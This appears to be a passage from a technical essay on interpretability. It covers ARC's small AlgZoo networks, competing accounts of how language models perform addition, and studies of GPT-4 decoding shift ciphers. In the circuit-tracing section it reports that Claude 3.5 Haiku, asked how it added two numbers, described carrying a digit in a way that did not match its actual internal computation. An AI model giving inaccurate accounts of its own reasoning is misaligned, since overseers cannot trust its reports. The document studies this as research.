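The state also has to encode which of the two largest numbers is smaller. According to the same reader, it does so with an offset about a quarter the size of the main spiral. This offset raises the scores of later positions when the largest number comes first and lowers them when it comes last. The largest number also silences neurons that compare inputs. If it comes first, it silences a different set for each distance between the two numbers, but if it comes last, it silences all of them.

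These patterns came from observing the network's activity. Another commenter asked for a version that deduced the correlations from the weights and ended with an estimate of the accuracy. The reader replied that the set of active neurons is quite stable after a large input. While that set stays the same, the network is linear, so the reader could combine all the remaining steps into one matrix for each of the 90 pairs of positions. Three directions explained 94% to 98% of the variance in the scores when the largest number came first, and a single direction explained 87% to 93% when it came last. This is much closer to a calculation from the weights, but the comments do not estimate the accuracy.

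### Using the errors to find the mechanism

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have sorted the 432-parameter network's errors and used the pattern to locate its mechanism. The second reader came closest, by setting every number except the two largest to zero. The network's accuracy rose to 100%, and its oscillating circuits became much easier to see.

The result suggests that the network's method for handling two large numbers is sound and that its errors come from interference by the other eight. This is a useful clue for predicting the error rate, because it indicates which part of the calculation to model. But sequences with eight exact zeros are unlike anything in the training data. The 100% figure also needs qualifying, because in about 1.1% of random sequences at most one of the ten numbers is positive, and the zeros are then larger than the original second-largest number. The reader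 either rounded the figure, left these sequences out or scored the answers against the original sequence.

The same 1.1% of sequences, those whose second-largest number is negative, could be used to test the account based on leave-one-out maxima. Those maxima never fall below zero, so they cannot represent a negative second-largest number. The handmade network is wrong about 1% of the time, and its errors may be mostly on these sequences. If the trained network relied on the same quantities, it should also make unusually many errors on them. Errors on these sequences could account for at most 1.1 percentage points of its 4.7% error rate, though, so interference or some other cause would have to explain the rest. Another test would compare the errors when the largest number comes first with those when it comes last. If the network uses two encodings, they should fail in different ways.

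Almost every ablation the reader tried reduced accuracy sharply. As with the layers of the elimination network, these drops don't show what each neuron contributes.

### Work since January 2026

As of late September 2026, ARC had listed no later posts about AlgZoo. ARC has mostly worked on networks with random weights, which have no learned mechanism to find. A 2026 overview by one ARC researcher describes an algorithm that estimates the average output of random multilayer perceptrons more efficiently than sampling. The algorithm starts with the means, variances and higher-order correlations of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them.

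ARC has also launched a public contest to improve these estimates. One participant, jamesrahenry, writes in *predicting a network without running* that the contest's networks have 32 layers of 256 neurons.

This success may not carry over to recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step, whereas a multilayer perceptron has separate weights in each layer. ARC expects random recurrent networks to be much harder because reusing the same weights can build up structure that would be very unlikely in a random perceptron. Trained networks are harder still, because an estimator also needs information about the structure that training added. The ARC overview acknowledges that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind.

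In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director separates two questions that AlgZoo raises. The director thinks good explanations of trained networks very likely exist, but sees a less than even chance that finding them is not much harder than training the networks.

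## Language models doing addition and decoding ciphers

ARC trained each AlgZoo network on one task, so the correct answer was the obvious reference. Large language models are trained to predict the next token of text, and they learn arithmetic in the process. Researchers who study their arithmetic have mostly kept the correct answer as the reference, so the gap is the error rate. This gap can be small, as with Llama3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta that gets 97% of sums right when both numbers are at most 300.

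Three groups have tried to explain how language models produce such answers. Two of them chose numbers that are single tokens in both the input and the answer, so the model has to produce the whole answer in one prediction instead of digit by digit.

### Many heuristics added together

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models perform the four basic arithmetic operations, concentrating on Llama3-8B. They replaced one component's activation at a time with its activation on a different problem, and measured how far the probabilities moved from the original problem's answer towards the other problem's answer. Only a few attention heads mattered, and these copied the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs from layer 16 onwards produced the answer.

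About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those MLP layers were enough to do the arithmetic. When the researchers plotted each neuron's activity against the two numbers in the problem, many showed simple patterns. One neuron was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180. Others were active when a number was 2 more than a multiple of 5, or when the result had a 6 in the tens place. Many neurons also raised the logits of the answers that fit their pattern.

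In this account, the sum comes from the combined effect of several neurons, none of which computes it alone. Suppose that for 36 + 59 one neuron boosts results from 90 to 99, another boosts multiples of 5 and a third boosts odd numbers. 95 is the only number that all three boost. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". A heuristic here is a rule that gives the right answer on some inputs without carrying out the general algorithm.

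An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one heuristic. It counted a match when the heuristic applied to at least 60% of the prompts that activated the neuron most strongly. This threshold is strict for heuristics that cover a narrow range of results but lenient for broad ones. For example, the first number is even in half of all prompts, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would score about 50% on a heuristic for even first numbers.

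The ablations are better evidence. Removing all the neurons of one heuristic reduced accuracy on the prompts it applied to by an average of 29%, from a starting accuracy of about 95%, and reduced accuracy less on other prompts. The researchers also removed, for each prompt, neurons whose heuristics applied to it, which reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose heuristics did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer whose heuristics applied brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

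For the share of behaviour explained, the paper reports a *faithfulness* of 96% for the whole circuit. Let N be the right answer's logit divided by the largest logit. Then

faithfulness = (N with only the circuit − N with nothing) / (N with the full model − N with nothing),

where "nothing" means that every component outputs its average value. This isn't the same as getting 96% of the problems right. If the right answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, N is 0.95 but the model gives the wrong answer.

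### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examined three similarly sized models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Most of the detailed analysis is of GPT-J, which has simpler MLPs than Llama and got 80.5% of the sums right.

Kantamneni and Tegmark first studied how GPT-J represents a single number. The model's activations changed steadily as the number grew, but they also repeated with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The researchers therefore described each number a by nine quantities: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this representation a generalized helix, because a circle combined with a straight line makes a helix.

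They propose that the model adds by rotation, as in the clock algorithm for modular addition. For 36 + 59 the angles are:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Combined angle | What it says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 130° | 212° | 342° | Ends in 95 |

All four angles are the same for 195, so the model also needs the straight-line part, or some other signal of size, to rule that answer out.

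To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number and patched in the activation for the original number. At the most effective layer, the real activation raised the original answer's logit by 8.34. The fitted helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much, while the nine directions of greatest variance raised it by 6.13 and a polynomial by 3.09. Deleting the helix from the activation did about as much damage as deleting the whole activation, and a helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect.

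Further patching suggested that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. GPT-J still completed 80% of the prompts with about 1% of its neurons intact and the rest fixed at their averages. Replacing the inputs to the intact neurons with fitted waves preserved about 75% of their performance.

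The paper doesn't show how the MLPs combine the helices for the two numbers into the helix for their sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs multiply sines and cosines, but couldn't isolate that calculation. A memorized table of digit pairs could produce the same point on the circle. The helix for the sum also explained less in Llama3.1-8B, which they think probably uses a modified algorithm.

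The researchers do offer a reason for using circles. A straight line fitted to GPT-J's number representations had an R² of 0.997, yet adding numbers along that line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, while the model itself was right more than 80% of the time. A rough calculation explains the line's low accuracy. For numbers from 0 to 99, an R² of 0.997 means a typical error of about 1.6, and adding two such numbers raises it to about 2.2. The answer has to be within 0.5, which would happen about 18% of the time. This argument is normative because it concerns which representation would work best given the noise, but the researchers made it after they had found the helix.

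### A rough size and an exact last digit

Researchers at Anthropic gave a third account in 2025, for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their method, introduced in *Circuit Tracing*, replaces the model's MLPs with a component trained to imitate them. The component's units, called *features*, are easier to interpret than neurons. For a given prompt, the researchers draw a graph showing which features influence the answer and how they influence one another.

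The graph for 36 + 59 had two main paths. One estimated the size of the answer, combining "something near 36" and "something near 60" into "a sum near 92". The other worked out the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leading to features for sums ending in 5. Together they gave 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, which doesn't match the graph.

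The last-digit feature was also active in text with no plus sign. In one prompt, Haiku had to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose volume numbers count from 1959, and it predicted 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is strong evidence that the feature controls the last digit in that prompt. But an attribution graph covers only one prompt and describes the replacement model as well as the original, so it can't be used to estimate what share of all additions involve the feature.

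### Where the accounts conflict

| | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark | *Circuit Tracing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | Llama3-8B | GPT-J | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Main interventions | Patching components, removing neurons by heuristic | Patching in fitted helices and fitted neurons | Suppressing and swapping features |
| Behaviour explained | 96% faithfulness for the circuit | About 75% of performance with fitted neurons | Individual prompts |
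| Source of errors | Weak support for the right answer | Confusion between answers 10 apart | A poor estimate of size, by implication |

Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of model. The helix for the sum fitted worst in Llama, which was the main example for the bag of heuristics. The tests also differed in difficulty. GPT-J got only 23% of additions right in Nikankin and colleagues' test, which used numbers up to 300 and a bare prompt.

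The descriptions also overlap. A neuron whose activity follows a wave of period 2 in the sum is high for even results and low for odd ones. One group would call that part of a helix, and the other would call it a heuristic for even numbers. Haiku's last-digit path carries the same information as the circle of period 10, and Haiku's estimate of the sum's size could come from the circle of period 100 and the straight line.

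The accounts differ more clearly over how the last digit of the sum arises. Rotation applies one rule to every pair of digits, while a lookup table needs a separate entry for each of the 55 unordered pairs. Ablation could distinguish them, because removing the entry for 6 and 9 should damage only sums of numbers ending in those digits, whereas removing a neuron that contributes a wave should affect sums of every kind. The heuristic ablations were selective on average, but many of the heuristics were broad enough to fit either account.

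### What the errors added

No one found these mechanisms by studying the models' errors. Nikankin and colleagues located their circuit using only problems that the model answered correctly, and Kantamneni and Tegmark restricted their patching experiments in the same way. This reduces noise, but it also removes any gap between the models' answers and the correct ones from the data. Both groups returned to the errors after they had an explanation.

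Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the errors probably arose in reading the answer from the helix. If the model were forgetting to carry, which would turn 36 + 59 into 85, answers that were 10 too low should be more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference.

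The geometry makes that plausible. Suppose the model scores each candidate by adding the cosines of its angular distances from the right answer on the four circles, weighted equally. The right answer scores 4, an answer that is off by 10 scores 3.81, and an answer that is off by 1 scores only 1.12. GPT-J's logits did repeat with a period of 10. They also tended to fall as the numbers grew, which would explain why low answers were more common than high ones.

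However, the other two accounts predict the same errors. If Haiku's estimate of size were 89 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85. In a bag of heuristics, every neuron that depends on the last digit supports 85 and 95 equally, so only the neurons for size can distinguish them. The most common error is therefore evidence against forgotten carries, but it doesn't favour any of the three accounts over the others.

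Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers. The problems the model got wrong had more heuristic neurons on average, which counts against one explanation they had considered, that the model might lack enough heuristics for those problems. The neurons' total contribution to the right answer's logit differed slightly between the two groups. This difference comes close to restating the error, because an answer is wrong when some other answer has a higher logit. It also doesn't predict which wrong answer the model will give. None of the three studies meets ARC's standard of deducing the error rate from the weights.

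The downward slope in GPT-J's logits may come from its training to predict text. Correct addition gives no reason to prefer small numbers, but they are probably more common in text, so a network trained to predict text might well favour them. Kantamneni and Tegmark did not test this, but a study of other tasks had already shown how much frequencies in text can matter.

### Decoding probable and improbable sentences

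*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) starts from the problem that language models are trained to solve, predicting the next word of Internet text. It works out what kinds of errors this training should produce, then tests GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One task is to decode a *shift cipher*, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu".

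By Bayes' rule, the probability of a decoded message given the coded text is

P(message | code) ∝ P(code | message) × P(message).

Only one message can produce a given code under a known shift, so P(code | message) is zero for every other message, and it shouldn't matter how common the message is. But a network's estimates will rarely be exactly zero. Suppose it gives the right message a likelihood of 0.9 and one wrong message 0.1. If the wrong message is 100 times as probable as text, the right one ends up with a probability of only 8%. If the right message is 100 times as probable instead, it ends up with 99.9%.

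McCoy and colleagues made this comparison with three sets of sentences. The first was 100 sentences from a news site. The second replaced some of their words with unlikely ones of the same length, and the third shuffled the words of the second. A procedure that decodes one letter at a time would do equally well on all three, but GPT-4's accuracy with a shift of 13 fell from 51% on the news sentences to 13% on the shuffled ones.

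They also predicted better performance on tasks that appear more often in text. A shift of 13 is a convention for hiding spoilers in online forums, a shift of 3 is famous because Julius Caesar used it, and a shift of 1 is the simplest example. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on these three and below 3% on every other shift. Results on other tasks followed the same pattern:

| Task for GPT-4 | More common or probable version | Less common or probable version |
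|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 3: 76% | Shift of 2: 2% |
| Reverse a list of words | Probable sentence: 97% | Improbable sentence: 53% |
| Form a word from letters of other words | First letters: 76% | Second letters: 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse order: 32% |
| Sort numbers | Descending order: 80% | Ascending order: 82% |

The last row is a control, because web text mentions descending order only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order, compared with a ratio of about 150 for sorting words. Accuracy was nearly the same for both orders. These figures come from versions of GPT-4 released in June 2023, with simple prompts and no step-by-step working, so they are now mainly of historical interest. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some versions of a task are harder than others for such models, not that the models could never do them.

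### Choosing the wrong goal

If GPT-4's goal is to predict the next word, its failure on shifts of 2 is expected, and the question is how it combines evidence from the coded letters with its estimates of which text is likely. The same failure looks arbitrary if the goal is correct decoding, because someone who can shift letters by 1 and by 3 should be able to shift them by 2. A researcher who assumed that goal might search for a circuit that counts through the alphabet and try to find out why it fails at 2, even though GPT-4 may never have had such a circuit.

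One of GPT-4's errors shows what that combination might look like. With a shift of 8, it decoded "But this time, there may also be another reason" as "Say what you, think and then be silent". Almost none of the letters are right, but the comma comes after the third word in both, and six of the eight words in the wrong answer are the same length as the words they replace. The network seems to have used the layout of the coded text and filled it with familiar words. One example can't establish this, but it could be tested by patching in activations from a code with different word lengths and seeing whether the lengths in the answer change.

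Changing the goal explains the errors only if the network's estimates are also imperfect. An ideal next-word predictor would decode every message correctly, because correct decoding is the best prediction of what follows a request to decode. McCoy and colleagues' prediction therefore relies on an informal constrained reference, which also helps explain the effect of task frequency. In their count, a shift of 13 was about 60 times as common as a shift of 2, so the same improvement per example would reduce the training loss about 60 times as much for the shift of 13. A network with limited capacity or training should learn the common shift first.

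The researchers used the reference before the experiments to choose which inputs to compare. This is more convincing than fitting an explanation to errors already seen. But they found a pattern of behaviour, not a mechanism, because they did not look inside either model. McCoy and colleagues say that their analysis is at Marr's computational level, and that the models need not calculate a separate prior and likelihood. They also left out the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, so next-word prediction is only part of the models' training goal.

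### Later models and inferred priors

Models newer than the first versions of GPT-4 also did better with common shifts. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Prabhakar and others in which GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model than those in the addition studies, did well with shifts of 1, 3 and 13 but worse with others. *Strategy-Induct* tested a method for generating instructions that spell out a strategy for the task. The instructions helped most with the less common shifts, possibly because they explained how to wrap around the alphabet, so that moving back three places from b gives y.

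Its tests included *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The instructions also improved the weaker ones, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini at its low setting, so writing out steps had not removed all the avoidable errors. Neither is a current model. The analysis sorts results by how common the shift is, not by how probable the decoded sentence is, and reasoning could affect the two differently. For example, working letter by letter could make an uncommon shift much easier to decode, but the model might still replace the correct word with a more familiar one at the end.

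*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) tries to measure a model's expectations directly. It gives small versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 random strings of letters and treats the 26 possible shifts, including no shift, as candidate answers. Random letters contain no message, so every shift is equally plausible, and an unbiased model would assign each one a probability of about 3.8%. The method attributes any consistent preference to the model's prior. The inferred prior is therefore a fitted reference, and it needs a control. A model might favour 3 because Caesar's cipher used that shift or because 3 is a common number. Asking the model for a number from 0 to 25 without mentioning ciphers would help separate these explanations.

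### No computable optimum for natural text

The coin and Mess3 tasks provided an optimal probability for every possible next token, but addition and decoding don't. For addition, the reference gives the right answer but not how confident a text predictor should be in it or which mistakes the predictor should make. For ciphers, next-word prediction implies which errors should be more common, but not how common.

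Nobody knows the true distribution of natural text, so a researcher can measure the network's loss but can't subtract a reference's loss from it to get the gap, as she can with coins.

McCoy and colleagues had to use substitutes. They chose unlikely words with another language model and estimated how common each task was by counting examples in C4, a public collection of web text. In C4, a shift of 13 is by far the most common, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training data may differ from C4. They may be right, but when a reference is approximate, researchers can blame a mismatch on the approximation.

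Some researchers avoid the problem by controlling the text. The 2026 studies of belief states in language models used sequences from known hidden Markov processes, so they could compare internal activations with an exact optimum. The martingale test needs no known prior, but it can only show that a model's forecasts are inconsistent, not what they should have been. For a cipher, a researcher could write an artificial language with known word probabilities, train a small network to decode messages written in it, and vary how often each shift appears. The researcher could then compute the exact posterior for every coded message, including for an observer who misreads letters at a known rate.
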